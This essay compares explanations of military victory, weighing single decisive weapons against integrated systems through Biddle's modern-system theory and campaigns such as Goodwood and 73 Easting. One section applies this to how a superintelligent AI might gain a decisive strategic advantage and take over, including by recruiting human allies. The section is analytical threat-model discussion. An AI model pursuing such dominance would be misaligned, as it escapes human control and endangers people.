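# Single decisive technologies and integrated military systems as explanations of victory in war

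## What it means to say that a weapon won a war

Historians and strategists have long disagreed about how much weapons matter to victory. Some hold that a new weapon, such as the tank or the atomic bomb, can win a war for the side that has it. Others hold that a weapon matters only as part of an integrated military system, in which weapons, doctrine, training, supply, production and command work together. Defence ministries face the same question when they choose between buying better equipment and training the soldiers they already have. It also arises in the debate about artificial intelligence, because in some accounts of how an AI system could take over the world, it does so by inventing a technology that nobody could resist.

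*Armament and History* (reissued 1998), by the British general J. F. C. Fuller, covers warfare from classical antiquity to 1945. According to its publisher, the book argues that skill, leadership, strategy and numbers mattered, but armaments mattered most. Fuller had helped to plan early tank operations in the First World War. *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a study for the US Army by the historian Trevor Dupuy's Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It covered the fourth century BC to the Korean War and found no invention, apart from the atomic bomb, that had shifted the balance of power by itself. The shifts came from new tactical systems built around the inventions.

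In *Weapons for Strategic Effect*, the strategist Colin Gray (2001) distinguishes "the weapons with which war was decided" from "the weapons which decided the war". He remarks that it is easy to show film of Soviet T-34 tanks and American P-51 fighters on television, but hard to explain there the conditions that made them so effective. The Soviet Union fought with the T-34, but saying that the T-34 beat Germany is a claim about what would have happened without it. That claim means little until one specifies which victory is meant.

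### Battle, campaign and war

Armies plan their actions at several levels. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022; since revised, as noted in Maxwell's 2025 *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)*) describes an engagement as a clash that usually lasts minutes or hours and involves brigades or smaller units. A battle is a set of related engagements in which divisions and corps, with many thousands of soldiers each, fight for days or months. A campaign combines battles and other operations to achieve a larger objective, and the war as a whole serves a political aim.

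The division of war into levels is a convention. The U.S. Army's *Operations Change the Army's Approach to Sustainment* describes the manual's four levels of warfare as concepts without fixed boundaries. LeFever, a Marine Corps officer, argues in *Levels of Failure* (2020) that such models explain poorly how fighting serves policy. The words "battle", "campaign" and "war" are enough, though, for judging what a weapon did.

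A weapon can help win a battle without deciding the campaign. By 1918 the British and German armies had learned to break into and through enemy trench systems with artillery, infantry and, on the British side, tanks. They could win battles this way, but Gray points out that neither army had the transport to turn a breakthrough into a breakout that would decide a campaign.

The step from campaign to war is harder still, because it depends on politics. *Theory of Victory* (Bartholomees, 2008) retells an exchange between the American colonel Harry Summers and a North Vietnamese officer after the Vietnam War. Summers said that the United States had won all the battles. The officer replied that this might be so but was irrelevant. Egypt ended the 1973 war in serious military difficulty, with Israeli forces surrounding one of its two attacking armies. But it had crossed the Suez Canal and still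 held ground on the far side, and President Anwar Sadat could present the war to Egyptians as a victory and go on to negotiate a peace.

Bartholomees concludes from such cases that victory is ultimately a matter of opinion, which is a stronger claim than necessary. Saddam Hussein claimed to have won in 1991 because his regime survived, but the American-led coalition had driven his army out of Kuwait, and that is a fact. It is more defensible to say that winning a war means obtaining a political result, which success in the field may or may not bring about.

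The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, whom Bartholomees quotes, saw three elements in victory: the enemy loses more material strength than the victor, loses his morale, and admits both by giving up his aims. Weapons act directly on material strength, but they affect the other two only through the minds of soldiers and governments. Even Fuller accepted this. Smith (1999), in *J.F.C. Fuller*, quotes him as saying that the true object of war is "mental submission" and that each battle should be a step towards ending the war. Fuller ranked armaments above everything else, yet he also located military strength in the cooperation of individuals and masses.

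How good a weapon has to be also depends on what its owner is trying to do. By Gray's account, the Royal Air Force began the Battle of Britain in 1940 with marginally inferior equipment and less skilful pilots. But the Germans needed control of the air over the Channel and south-east England before they could invade, whereas the British needed only to keep fighting there. The British had aircraft good enough for that, a working air defence system and a sound plan, and they were fighting over friendly territory.

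### Technology, preponderance and force employment

In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle sorted the usual explanations of victory into three groups. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) explains them plainly.

The technology explanation attributes victory to better weapons. In one version, the weapons of a period favour either attack or defence for all sides. The machine gun, for example, helped defenders, and the tank then gave the advantage back to attackers. In another version, the outcome depends on which of two particular opponents has the better weapons, such as more capable tanks or aircraft.

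Preponderance means having more soldiers, weapons or economic resources than the opponent. The rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength comes from this way of thinking, as do the many theories of international politics that measure a state's power by its population or output.

Force employment is the doctrine and tactics by which an army uses its soldiers and weapons. Doctrine is the army's accepted teaching about how to fight. Much of modern doctrine concerns combined arms, which means using infantry, armour, artillery, aircraft and engineers together so that each covers the others' weaknesses. All of this depends on logistics, which means moving forces and supplying them with fuel, ammunition, food and spare parts.

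Biddle complained that each family of theories sounds plausible but that nobody had proved any of them. He found no solid evidence for the three-to-one rule or for the Lanchester equations, which model how two forces wear each other down. Predictions based on tactics, morale and leadership also had a poor record. His own theory, the "modern system", is a force-employment theory that he tried to make precise enough to test.

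Scholars widely cite superior arms as an important reason, and sometimes the main one, why a few European countries came to dominate the world from the sixteenth century, according to Hariri and Wingender's *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816 2023*. *War and Technology* (2009), from the American foreign-policy institute FPRI, takes the more moderate position that technology shapes the conduct of war more than any other outside force, but "opens doors" without determining who walks through them. This position is hard to keep to in practice. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can slip into treating technology as the cause without stating or defending the assumption.

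The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* (2018) reports that Dupuy, in his later work, found only six tactical systems in which weapons and tactics matched well enough to bring decisive results with small losses. They run from Alexander the Great's around 340 BC, through those of Rome, the Mongols, medieval England and Napoleon, to the German armoured offensives of 1940. The list rests on one historian's judgement, and its last entry is contested. The Institute's own writer, replying to a reader, calls the German method an evolution that gave Germany an advantage for perhaps two years. Napoleon's inclusion suggests that armies have sometimes transformed their fighting power with the weapons they already had, since Gray finds it hard to identify any new technology in what Napoleon did.

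In real campaigns the three families are difficult to separate. Allied tanks in 1944 and 1945 were technically inferior to German ones, and the Allies compensated with aircraft, artillery, infantry, greater numbers, and tactics that moved their tanks to the flank or rear of the enemy's. Gray adds that this worked because the Allies had already beaten the German air force over Germany early in 1944. Otherwise, the inferiority of their tanks might have lost them the campaign in France. How much tank design mattered therefore depended on the outcome of the earlier air battle.

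### Why shares of the credit do not add up

When factors depend on one another like this, asking what share of a victory each contributed gives misleading answers. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose that an army starts with a fighting power of 1 and needs 5 to win. Better weapons, better skill, and better supply each double its fighting power. With all three, the army has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and wins. With only two, it has 4 and loses, so each improvement is *necessary* for victory. But none is *sufficient*, because any one improvement alone gives only 2.

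Suppose three historians write about the war. The historian of weapons notes that fighting power would have fallen from 8 to 4 without the new weapons, and credits them with half of the result. The historians of training and supply use the same reasoning to credit their own factors with half each. Their arithmetic is correct, but the three shares add up to 150% because each historian credits a single factor with an effect that depended on all three.

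The puzzle gets worse because the weapons' contribution depends on when they arrive. The new weapons add 1 to the unimproved army, taking it from 1 to 2, but they add 4 to an army that already has the skill and the supply, taking it from 4 to 8. One can devise a rule that gives each factor a third of the credit, so that the total is 100%, but the rule does not show what would have happened without the weapons.

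Whether a weapon was decisive also depends on how strong the enemy was. If winning had needed only 3, the army could have given up any one of its improvements and still won, so none would have been necessary. If winning had needed only 2, any one of them would have been sufficient. The weapon is the same in every case, so calling it decisive is a claim about the margin of victory as well as about the weapon.

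In some real wars, by contrast, the outcome had more causes than it needed. Gray thinks that Germany's defeat in 1945 is easy to over-explain. In his view, either poor choices of policy and strategy or the neglect of logistics and intelligence would have been enough to cancel out the army's brilliance in the field. A historian who imagined away one failing at a time would find that Germany still lost, and might wrongly conclude that none of the failings mattered.

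Multiplication fits some features of war well. A factor close to zero makes the whole product small, and weapons can be that factor. Germany and the United States both entered the Second World War with submarines whose torpedoes often failed, and Gray sees hardly any way for a crew to work around a torpedo that does not explode. The case for integrated systems therefore does not justify neglecting equipment. In multiplication, strength in one factor can also make up for weakness in another. Early in the Pacific War, Japanese military aircraft were better than American ones, but American pilots more than offset the difference with new tactics and training. However, nobody can measure the factors, and Gray cites the historian Williamson Murray's warning that a change in weapons need not produce a change of similar size in results. The multiplication example explains the logic of necessity and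 sufficiency but would be a poor tool for forecasting a battle.

A *decisive technology* would have to bring victory whatever the rest of the two sides' forces were like. In the example, a weapon that multiplied fighting power by 5 would win for an otherwise ordinary army, but an army with half the ordinary skill and half the ordinary supply would need one that multiplied its power by 20. A decisive technology is logically possible. Dupuy allowed for one exception to his pattern, strategic nuclear weapons, and said that their full significance had yet to be tested in war.

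### Superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), supplied the terms people now use to discuss the same question about AI. A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of them, far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead, in technology and other areas, large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Because the definition includes more than technology, that lead could come from one invention or from many advantages together.

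The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that such a lead depends on the period, because technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might fall well short today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than threatening to destroy it, since a ruler has to be safe from attack as well as able to attack.

There is no agreed historical example of a weapon winning a war by itself. In the comments on KatjaGrace's reading-group post *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader proposed the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, in which a few hundred men overthrew empires of millions. Others objected that hostage-taking, disease and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of the Spanish success. Daniel Kokotajlo later replied that an AI could also find allies among human factions. He thereby defended the idea that a small actor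 can win against enormous odds, but gave up the idea that superior weapons alone explain the win.

If victory has usually needed a whole system, that requirement may apply to any actor, however intelligent. Gray lists seventeen dimensions of strategy, and a machine would face several of them just as a general does, including geography, time, chance and an adversary with a will of its own. Ammunition would still have to reach the front, and the enemy government would still have to decide to give in.

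Or the pattern may reflect human limits. Dupuy found that how quickly armies absorbed new weapons depended mainly on military leaders and much less on the rate of invention. Armies may have needed years to fit tactics to a weapon because officers resist change, units train badly or services distrust one another. If so, an actor without those faults might design the weapon and the system around it at the same time.

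The second reading makes a stronger case that a superintelligence could win a war, but it does not support the claim that a weapon can win one by itself. In the example, an AI that could only invent better weapons would still have a fighting power of 2. An AI that could also provide the skill and organise the supply would have 8, and it would have achieved this by building an integrated system faster than people can.

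## How dispersal, cover and combined arms blunt new firepower

Biddle uses the term "modern system" for a way of fighting that keeps most of an army out of the enemy's sight and reach. Its tactical elements are cover, concealment, dispersion, suppression, small-unit manoeuvre and combined arms. At the scale of divisions and corps, it adds depth, reserves and differential concentration. In *Military Power*, Biddle argues that European armies developed this combination in 1917 and 1918 because weapons had made older methods suicidal.

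*Defense at Low Force Levels* (Biddle, David Gray and colleagues, 1991) describes how military writers before the First World War, such as Wilhelm Balck and Jean Colin, concluded that a frontal attack could no longer succeed against machine guns and rapid-fire artillery. An attacker had to find a flank or a gap in the line, so officers calculated how many men per metre a defender needed to leave neither. From late 1914 trenches ran the whole length of the Western Front, leaving no flank to attack, and soldiers who advanced in dense lines over open ground died in enormous numbers.

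Armies could blunt the enemy's firepower by reducing their own exposure, meaning the share of a force that the enemy can see and hit at a given moment. German stormtroops did this in the spring offensives of 1918, as did the Allied armies later that year. Biddle argues that weapons since then have mainly increased the distance at which exposure is fatal.

### How the tactical elements depend on one another

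Cover is anything solid enough to stop a projectile, such as earth, masonry or sandbags. Concealment hides a soldier without necessarily protecting him. Dispersion spreads soldiers out so that each shell hits fewer of them. An army that never had to move could survive quite well with only these three measures.

Attackers have to leave cover, and suppressive fire makes that possible by keeping defenders from looking up and aiming, whether or not it kills them. Under a definition that the Dupuy Institute reproduces, the effect lasts only while the fire continues and for a brief, indeterminate period afterwards. The attackers therefore have to move while the shells are still falling, and the gunners have to stop just before their own side reaches the enemy position. If they stop a few minutes early, the defenders will be back at their machine guns while the attackers are still in the open.

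Small units can make good use of those minutes. A group of ten or so can run from one fold in the ground to the next while a neighbouring group fires to protect it, but a line of several hundred men cannot, because the ground rarely offers cover to all of them at once. Small groups scattered over broken ground cannot see their commander and often cannot hear him, so sergeants and lieutenants have to choose the route and the moment themselves. Dispersion therefore works only in an army whose junior leaders can act alone, which is one reason many armies have failed to adopt the system.

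The 1991 study's comparison of infantry, armour, artillery and aircraft by mobility, firepower, visibility and "hardness", or ability to survive fire, shows why armies need to combine them. An American M1 tank can move at about 65 kilometres an hour, against perhaps 5 for infantry on foot, and only heavy weapons can penetrate its front armour at long range. But its crew can fire only at what they can see, and it cannot cross steep slopes or the thick woods that infantry can enter. Artillery can hit targets behind a hill, though with limited accuracy, and a tank under bombardment can usually drive away. Aircraft can gather quickly from great distances, but an F-16 of the period might carry only six missiles, and it flies too fast to find hidden targets easily. Defenders who have dug in against artillery cannot easily move when infantry get behind them, and if they do move, the artillery can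 catch them in the open.

Dispersal, cover and combined arms take time. Biddle and colleagues list ways an attacking force can save lives by giving up speed. It can leave the roads, then add smoke and suppressive artillery fire, then scout the position carefully or send infantry ahead on foot. Staying well hidden also slows an army, and an attacker cannot always accept the delay.

### The arithmetic of exposure

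A simple calculation, separate from Biddle's own model, shows how exposure changes the value of a better weapon:

losses = soldiers × share exposed × chance of hitting an exposed soldier

Suppose two armies of 1,000 soldiers come under the same kind of fire. One exposes 80% of its soldiers and the other 10%. If the chance of hitting an exposed soldier is 0.3, the first army loses 240 soldiers and the second loses 30. If a better weapon doubles that chance to 0.6, the losses rise to 480 and 60.

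The weapon has doubled losses in both armies, but the gap between their losses has grown from 210 soldiers to 420. The first army has lost almost half its strength and probably cannot carry on, while the second has lost 6% and can. If the same fire continues for three rounds, with each army exposing the same share of its survivors in each round, the gap becomes much larger.

| Share exposed | Survivors of 1,000 after three rounds, old weapon | Survivors of 1,000 after three rounds, new weapon |
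|---|---|---|
| 80% | 439 | 141 |
| 10% | 913 | 831 |

The same arithmetic explains why Biddle thinks numbers matter less than people suppose. Extra soldiers help only if they live long enough to fight. An army of 5,000 that exposed 80% of its soldiers to the new weapon would have about 703 left after three rounds, fewer than the 831 survivors of the well-hidden army that began with 1,000. This assumes that the enemy has enough guns and ammunition to fire at every exposed soldier, which a small force might not.

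A weapon's value therefore also depends on its target. In the first round, the new weapon inflicts 240 extra losses on the poorly hidden army and only 30 on the well-hidden one. A defence ministry that tested it only against the first army would badly overestimate its effect on the second. Biddle makes this criticism of official analyses that compare weapons while holding tactics constant.

Trevor Dupuy concluded from historical casualty figures that any account of how weapons cause casualties must include dispersion, because armies spread out as weapons became deadlier. The Dupuy Institute traces this finding to a 1964 study of weapon lethality and to his book *The Evolution of Weapons and Warfare* (1980). The institute uses it to challenge the common assumption that more lethal weapons will make battles bloodier.

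The formula is too simple because it treats exposure as something that only the army under fire controls. Better sensors can also raise exposure by finding soldiers who would once have stayed hidden. Biddle accepts that a technology able to find and destroy any target, whatever the terrain and however well hidden, would overturn the modern system. Exposure would then be 100% for everyone, regardless of skill at hiding. In 2004 he did not think any such technology was close.

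### Depth, reserves and differential concentration

Good tactics get soldiers across the ground in front of them, but whether an offensive then succeeds depends on where both sides have placed the rest of their forces. The attacker can mass his forces in one sector and hold the rest of the front thinly, which Biddle calls differential concentration. The defender does not know which sector the attacker will choose, so he has to guard all of them until he finds out, and then shift forces to the threatened one. Biddle and colleagues treat the battle as a race between the attacker's concentration and the defender's response.

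Their equations for the start of the race are simple. If *F* is the number of armoured vehicles that the defender has placed forward, *n* the number of defensive lines, *a* the length of the attacked sector and *w* the length of the whole frontier, then the strength *L* that the attacker meets on each line is

L = (F ÷ n) × (a ÷ w)

A hypothetical defender has 4,000 armoured vehicles for a 600-kilometre frontier. He spreads 3,000 evenly along it in three equal lines and keeps 1,000 in reserve. If the enemy attacks along 60 kilometres, each line has 100 vehicles in that sector. Biddle and colleagues estimate that Central European terrain has room for about 10 to 20 armoured vehicles per kilometre in a single assault wave. Even at the lower figure, the attacker can send 600 vehicles against the 100 in the first line, a six-to-one advantage.

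If all 1,000 reserve vehicles reached the third line before the attacker did, that line would have 1,100 vehicles, and a wave of 600 would be badly outnumbered. The attacker therefore has to get through before the reserves arrive.

The defender could instead put all 4,000 vehicles in a single forward line. The attacked sector would then hold 400, and the initial odds would be only three to two. But there would be nothing behind the line if it broke, and a dense line is a good artillery target. Depth reduces the number of defenders each volley can hit. It also wears down the attacker's organisation. When an attack starts, the artillery has its targets, the infantry is close to the tanks and every unit knows its neighbours. After several kilometres of fighting, units have lost contact with one another and commanders have to improvise fire support. Biddle and colleagues call this an "entropic"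 effect, and it weakens the attack in addition to the casualties. Each extra line also gives the reserves more time to arrive.

Once the reserves arrive, the defender can use them to reinforce a line in the attacker's path or to counterattack the side of his advance. A counterattack threatens to cut the leading troops off from their supplies. The attacker cannot know where it will come, so he has to guard his whole flank, which grows longer as he advances. In most cases, the defender does best to divide his reserves between the two roles so that one more unit would remove the same number of attackers from the assault in either role. As the attacker penetrates further, the best division shifts towards counterattack.

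Biddle and colleagues used this reasoning to reject a belief widely held in the late 1980s, that a defence must collapse below a fixed number of divisions per kilometre of front, whatever the size of the attacking army. Thin forces do favour the attacker. If both armies in the example were half as large, each line would have 50 vehicles, but the terrain would still admit a first wave of 600, and the odds would be twelve to one. However, the attacker would have fewer troops to follow that wave. The defender could also compensate by keeping a larger share of his army in reserve and counterattacking more, so the minimum depends on doctrine and on the enemy.

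### The formal model

Biddle turned this account into a mathematical model that predicts ground gained, casualties and duration from force employment, numbers and technology. An army has more offensive capability if it can destroy a larger defending force over a larger territory, with fewer losses of its own and in less time. These aims conflict, so one number cannot measure an army's power for every purpose. For example, a government might accept heavier losses to win quickly, or a longer war to reduce its losses.

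The 1991 version uses curves to show how an attacker trades speed against losses. For any given local balance of forces, the first curve gives the attacker's casualties at each speed. Casualties rise with speed, and rise fastest at high speeds, because a sensible commander who slows down first takes the precautions that save the most lives for the least delay. Each curve in a second set joins the combinations of speed and casualties that gain the same amount of ground before the defender's reserves stop the advance. The best speed is where the first curve just touches the highest-gain curve it can reach in the second set. Minefields and other barriers raise casualties at every speed, most of all at high speed, so the attacker does best to slow down but still gains less ground.

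The whole battle then becomes a two-player game. The defender's plan, *s*, consists of four choices: how much of his force to put forward, how deep to make the defence, how many forward troops to withdraw from each line before it falls, and how many reserves to use for counterattack. The attacker sees the plan and chooses a speed, *v*. If *G(s, v)* is the ground gained, the predicted result is

G* = min over s of [ max over v of G(s, v) ]

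The defender picks the plan that minimises what the attacker can achieve with the best reply. Letting the attacker see that plan is a deliberately pessimistic assumption. A defence that prevents a breakthrough under this rule would also prevent one if neither side could see the other's plan. The full expression for *G* is too complicated to solve directly, so the team wrote a computer program to search for the answer. They tested its assumptions in experiments with JANUS, a detailed combat simulation. These show that the simple model agrees with a more elaborate one, which is weaker evidence than agreement with real battles.

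The 2004 version of the model also includes exposure. *Blitzkrieg reconsidered* (2015) applies that version to the five-day war between Russia and Georgia in 2008 and explains several of its inputs. In the model, an army that defends without the modern system has 50% of its forward troops exposed. Technology is measured by the average date at which each side's main aircraft and armoured vehicles entered service, weighted by how many of each it used. This is crude because a newer tank may not be better and an old one may have modern sights. The model compares the ground gained with the depth of the defence to decide whether the attacker has broken through.

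The model's prediction for Georgia was wrong. It predicted that the Georgians would contain the Russian attack with half of their defenders exposed, and that the Russians would break through only if exposure reached 95%. The Russians did break through, and they advanced much faster than the model's highest speed for a successful assault, covering about 60 kilometres in a day by one measure and 20 by another. The study suggests that shock damaged the Georgians' morale and cohesion. The model does omit this effect, since its defenders can be killed or bypassed but cannot lose heart. But the case is a single short war with inputs estimated afterwards, and the Georgians had no prepared defences when they met the Russians, unlike the organised defence in depth that the model describes.

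### What the theory covers

Biddle confines the theory to the control of territory in mid- to high-intensity land war. One review, also titled *Military Power*, gives the Arab-Israeli wars and the fighting in Afghanistan and the Balkans as examples of mid-intensity war, and conventional wars between great powers as high-intensity. The theory does not cover guerrilla war, nuclear war or war at sea, where ships cannot shelter behind a hill or scatter through a village. It also does not predict political outcomes, since Biddle accepts that a weak but determined state can beat a strong one that lacks the will to continue.

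Readers disagree about how strong the claim is within those limits. Kugler's review for the American Political Science Association, *Military Power* (2005), presents force employment as being as important as numbers and technology. Biddle says it mattered more than either in the wars of the twentieth century. But he accepts that numbers or technology can sometimes overwhelm better tactics, as Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Biddle* (2006) points out in correcting another blogger. He thought the American-led coalition's weapons would probably have beaten Iraq in 1991 however the two sides had fought. How many casualties that victory involved is a separate question, and his theory is meant to explain that as well as who took the ground.

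### Was the modern system new in 1918?

One could object to Biddle's choice of 1918 as the turning point by arguing that the elements of the modern system are older, or that mechanisation later changed warfare more than he allows.

The separate elements are older than their combination. Soldiers used cover and kept reserves long before the machine gun, and Dupuy traces the relationship between lethality and dispersion over many centuries. Biddle describes armies drawing lessons about firepower from the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War. But his argument rests on the combination, which he calls a tightly interrelated complex. Light infantry of the eighteenth century could scatter and hide, but the main body of the army still fought in close order and could survive doing so. By 1918 the main body had to disperse as well, and it could attack while dispersed only with suppressive fire and junior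 leaders who acted independently. Older examples of one element or another therefore do little to weaken his argument. A much better counterexample would be an earlier army that normally fought with all of them together.

Mechanisation is a harder case for Biddle, who argues that tanks and aircraft made the modern system more necessary without replacing it. The German army broke through in March 1918 with very few tanks, and a British armoured attack with a great many tanks failed in Normandy in 1944 against a deep, well-hidden defence. These cases count against the idea that the tank itself ended the trench stalemate.

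Dispersal, cover and combined arms count for less against the view that engines changed what an army could do after a breakthrough. Colin Gray pointed out that in 1918 neither side had the transport to turn a breakthrough into a decisive campaign. In the 1991 model the attacker wins by outrunning the defender's reserves, and a force moving at tank speed can reach headquarters and supply depots that men on foot could not reach in time. Motor transport also speeds up the reserves, so the net effect depends on which side uses it better. Biddle maintains that results between two armies that both use the modern system have changed surprisingly little since 1918. If so, mechanisation made campaigns faster and defeat more sudden for armies that used the system badly, but gave neither side a lasting advantage when both used it well.

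## Three campaigns and one simulated tank battle as tests of Biddle's theory

Biddle wanted hard tests for his theory, so he chose three campaigns that, according to the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of his book, appeared to favour explanations based on numbers or on the general state of weapons technology. They are a German offensive in 1918, a British armoured attack in Normandy in 1944 and the American-led war against Iraq in 1991. He also used a computer simulation of one tank battle from the 1991 war, in which he could change the tactics or the weapons and see how losses changed.

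### Michael and Goodwood

On 21 March 1918 the German army began Operation Michael, an attack on the British Third and Fifth Armies near the Somme. Biddle's theory implies a breakthrough, because the attackers used modern-system tactics against a shallow British defence. The weapons available suggested that the attack would fail, because machine guns and artillery had favoured defenders for more than three years and the Germans had very few tanks. The Germans' numerical advantage was only modest, which also suggested failure.

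The Germans broke through and advanced about 40 miles (64 kilometres). But they suffered an estimated 250,000 casualties, and the Allied position in France survived. The case is good evidence that an army could break a trench line without tanks, though it gives no reason to think that better tactics could win the campaign.

Biddle's book discusses two other possible explanations of the breakthrough, fog and the weight of the German attack. The fog would have hidden the attackers from British machine-gunners whatever tactics the Germans used. The weight of the attack came from differential concentration, which Biddle counts as force employment, but someone who thinks numbers decide battles could count the resulting local superiority as evidence for that view. Michael is therefore stronger evidence against the technology explanation than against the numbers explanation.

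In Operation Goodwood, from 18 to 20 July 1944, the predictions were reversed. The British attacked near Caen with massed tanks, heavy air support and far more men and vehicles than the Germans had. Weapons and numbers both predicted success, but Biddle's theory predicts failure because the British sent their tanks forward on a narrow front, in the open and with poor support from the other arms, against a deep, well-camouflaged defence with large reserves. The attack stopped after roughly ten kilometres. By Biddle's figures, a German force with only 230 tanks destroyed 500 British and Canadian ones.

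Goodwood counts against the idea that tanks and aircraft had given attackers a general advantage. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the side with better technology than its opponent wins, because German tanks were technically better than Allied ones. In *Military Power*, Biddle rejects German tank quality as the main reason the British did not break out. He also rejects the claim that the British commander, Bernard Montgomery, never intended a breakout. If Montgomery had wanted only to keep German armour busy, the lack of a breakout would be weak evidence about British tactics.

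A week later American forces broke out of western Normandy in Operation Cobra, which also began with a massive air bombardment. Weapons had not changed in a week, so technology cannot explain why the earlier attack failed and Cobra succeeded. But numbers might, since most of the German armour in Normandy was facing the British.

### Why so few Coalition soldiers died in 1991

The Gulf War requires a different test because all the theories implied that the American-led Coalition would beat Iraq. They disagree about why the Coalition's losses were so low. It sent 795,000 troops, of whom 240 died, fewer than one in 3,000. Biddle (1996) calculates in *Victory Misunderstood* that this rate was less than a tenth of the Israeli loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967 and less than a twentieth of the German rate in Poland in 1939 or France in 1940.

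Forecasters had expected far heavier losses. According to *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, the US Third Army forecast up to 20,000 Americans killed or wounded in the first five days of fighting, and a war of six months. The ground war lasted about four days. VII Corps, the American-led force that did the heaviest fighting, had 47 dead and 192 wounded. Biddle found that even the best published forecast was too high by a factor of three, and the next best by a factor of six. Most were more than ten times too high, and some official projections were reportedly more than 200 times too high.

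Most military forecasting methods at the time compared the numbers and technical qualities of weapons, and Biddle treats the forecasts' failure as a warning about such methods. His own explanation fits the result better than the forecasts did, but he published it five years after the war, when he already knew the result.

The war began with almost six weeks of bombing. Iraq had 26 divisions of conscript infantry in a defensive belt near the border, nine better army divisions behind them and eight divisions of the elite Republican Guard further back. On 24 February the Coalition attacked on the ground, with its main force going around the western end of the belt. Many conscripts surrendered. From 26 February VII Corps fought the Republican Guard and other armoured units covering the Iraqi retreat. The corps destroyed as many as 1,350 tanks and lost no more than 36 armoured vehicles of all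 kinds to enemy fire.

Enough Iraqi tanks survived the bombing to cast doubt on the explanation that air power had already won. Bombing destroyed about 48% of Iraq's tanks and almost 60% of its artillery, but about 2,000 tanks survived, and the Republican Guard had lost less than a quarter of its tanks. Biddle estimates that 600 to 2,000 Iraqi tanks actively fought back, while the whole German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944.

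Better tanks do not seem to explain the low American losses. The US Army's M1A1 had a powerful gun, advanced armour and thermal sights, which detect heat and let a crew see through darkness and dust. If these had kept losses down, troops without them should have suffered more. Yet the US Marines, who fought mainly in M60A1 tanks from the 1960s, most without thermal sights, lost a smaller share of their tanks than the Army did. Biddle adds that American units with M1A1s had fought hundreds of mock battles at the Army's National Training Center in California against a skilled opposing force with simulated Soviet T-72s, and had almost always lost. This is weaker evidence, because the opposing force trains there permanently and knows the ground.

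The Coalition also did not need a large advantage in numbers where the fighting took place. At Medina Ridge, an American brigade made a frontal attack on a Republican Guard brigade of roughly equal size in prepared positions. The Americans destroyed the Iraqi armour in 40 minutes without losing a soldier.

The political scientist John Mueller (1995) put more weight on Iraqi morale. In *The Perfect Enemy*, he complained that well-known accounts of the American success had hardly considered it. He wrote that the Americans "gave a war and no one showed up", a remark Biddle quotes. This fits the conscripts at the border but fits the Republican Guard badly. Guard infantry fired at American vehicles from a few hundred metres away, and some let the tanks pass and then attacked them from behind. At least one Guard unit also counterattacked after losing its positions.

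Biddle argues that poor Iraqi skill cannot by itself explain the Coalition's low losses either. The Israelis in 1967, the British against the Italians in North Africa in 1941 and the Royal Marines against Argentine conscripts in 1982 were all much better soldiers than their opponents, yet each lost at least ten times as large a share of their men as the Coalition did. Biddle admits that nobody can measure such gaps in skill precisely. He concludes that new weapons made Iraqi mistakes far more costly than similar mistakes had been in earlier wars, and that American crews were skilled enough to exploit them. The case therefore counts against any single-factor explanation, including force employment.

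### Refighting the battle of 73 Easting

73 Easting is a north–south line on the military map of the Iraqi desert. On the afternoon of 26 February 1991, in a sandstorm, three cavalry troops of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment, with a total of 68 armoured vehicles, attacked a Republican Guard brigade there. Captain H. R. McMaster's troop, which had nine tanks and twelve Bradley fighting vehicles, destroyed 37 T-72 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle, which included an Iraqi counterattack after dark, the Iraqis had lost 113 armoured vehicles. Their fire had destroyed one Bradley and killed one American.

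The Iraqis had made serious mistakes. They had piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, as Western armies do. The mounds were visible from thousands of metres away on the flat desert, and American shells passed through both the sand and the vehicle behind it. Iraqi observation posts sent no warning of the attack. After weeks of bombing, crews had learned to stay out of their vehicles, and when the first tanks exploded, many soldiers thought it was another air raid and took shelter. In one sector, 18 minutes passed before the Americans saw any return fire.

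The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US Defense Department, reconstructed the battle with the Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The researchers surveyed the battlefield and interviewed participants, then showed them a three-dimensional replay and corrected it until the accounts agreed. In *73 Easting Battle Replication*, Christenson and Zirkle (1992) put the battle into JANUS, the simulation Biddle's team had used to check its earlier model.

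Biddle used this simulation to see what would have happened if the Iraqis had dug in properly or been warned, and if the Americans had lacked thermal sights or command of the air. Command of the air matters in these runs mainly because it leaves fewer Iraqi vehicles with crews aboard when the ground attack begins. The top row of the table represents the battle as it happened.

| Iraqi tanks | Warning of attack | American thermal sights | American command of the air | American vehicles lost, out of 68 |
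|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind sand mounds | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Behind sand mounds | Yes | Yes | Yes | about 2 |
| Dug in | No | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Dug in | Yes | Yes | Yes | 48 |
| Behind sand mounds | No | No | Yes | 16 |
| Behind sand mounds | Yes | No | Yes | 39 |
| Behind sand mounds | No | No | No | 40 |

In the simulation, correcting only one Iraqi mistake hardly helped the Iraqis. A warning alone made almost no difference, and digging in alone raised American losses by three vehicles. Correcting both mistakes raised American losses from 2 vehicles to 48, compared with about 5 if the two effects had only added up, and reduced Iraqi losses from 86 vehicles to about 30.

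The reason is that each Iraqi mistake gave the Americans a separate way to win. Thermal sights let the Americans see more than 1,600 metres further than the Iraqis could in the sandstorm, so they could destroy tanks behind sand mounds before the crews saw anything. In the simulation, a properly dug-in tank sits at the bottom of a ramp, below ground except for the commander's hatch, and drives up to fire only when the commander sees a target. Against tanks dug in this way, the Americans had nothing to shoot at until they were close enough for the Iraqis to see them, so they lost their advantage in range. But if the Iraqis had no warning, many of these tanks still lacked crews when the Americans arrived.

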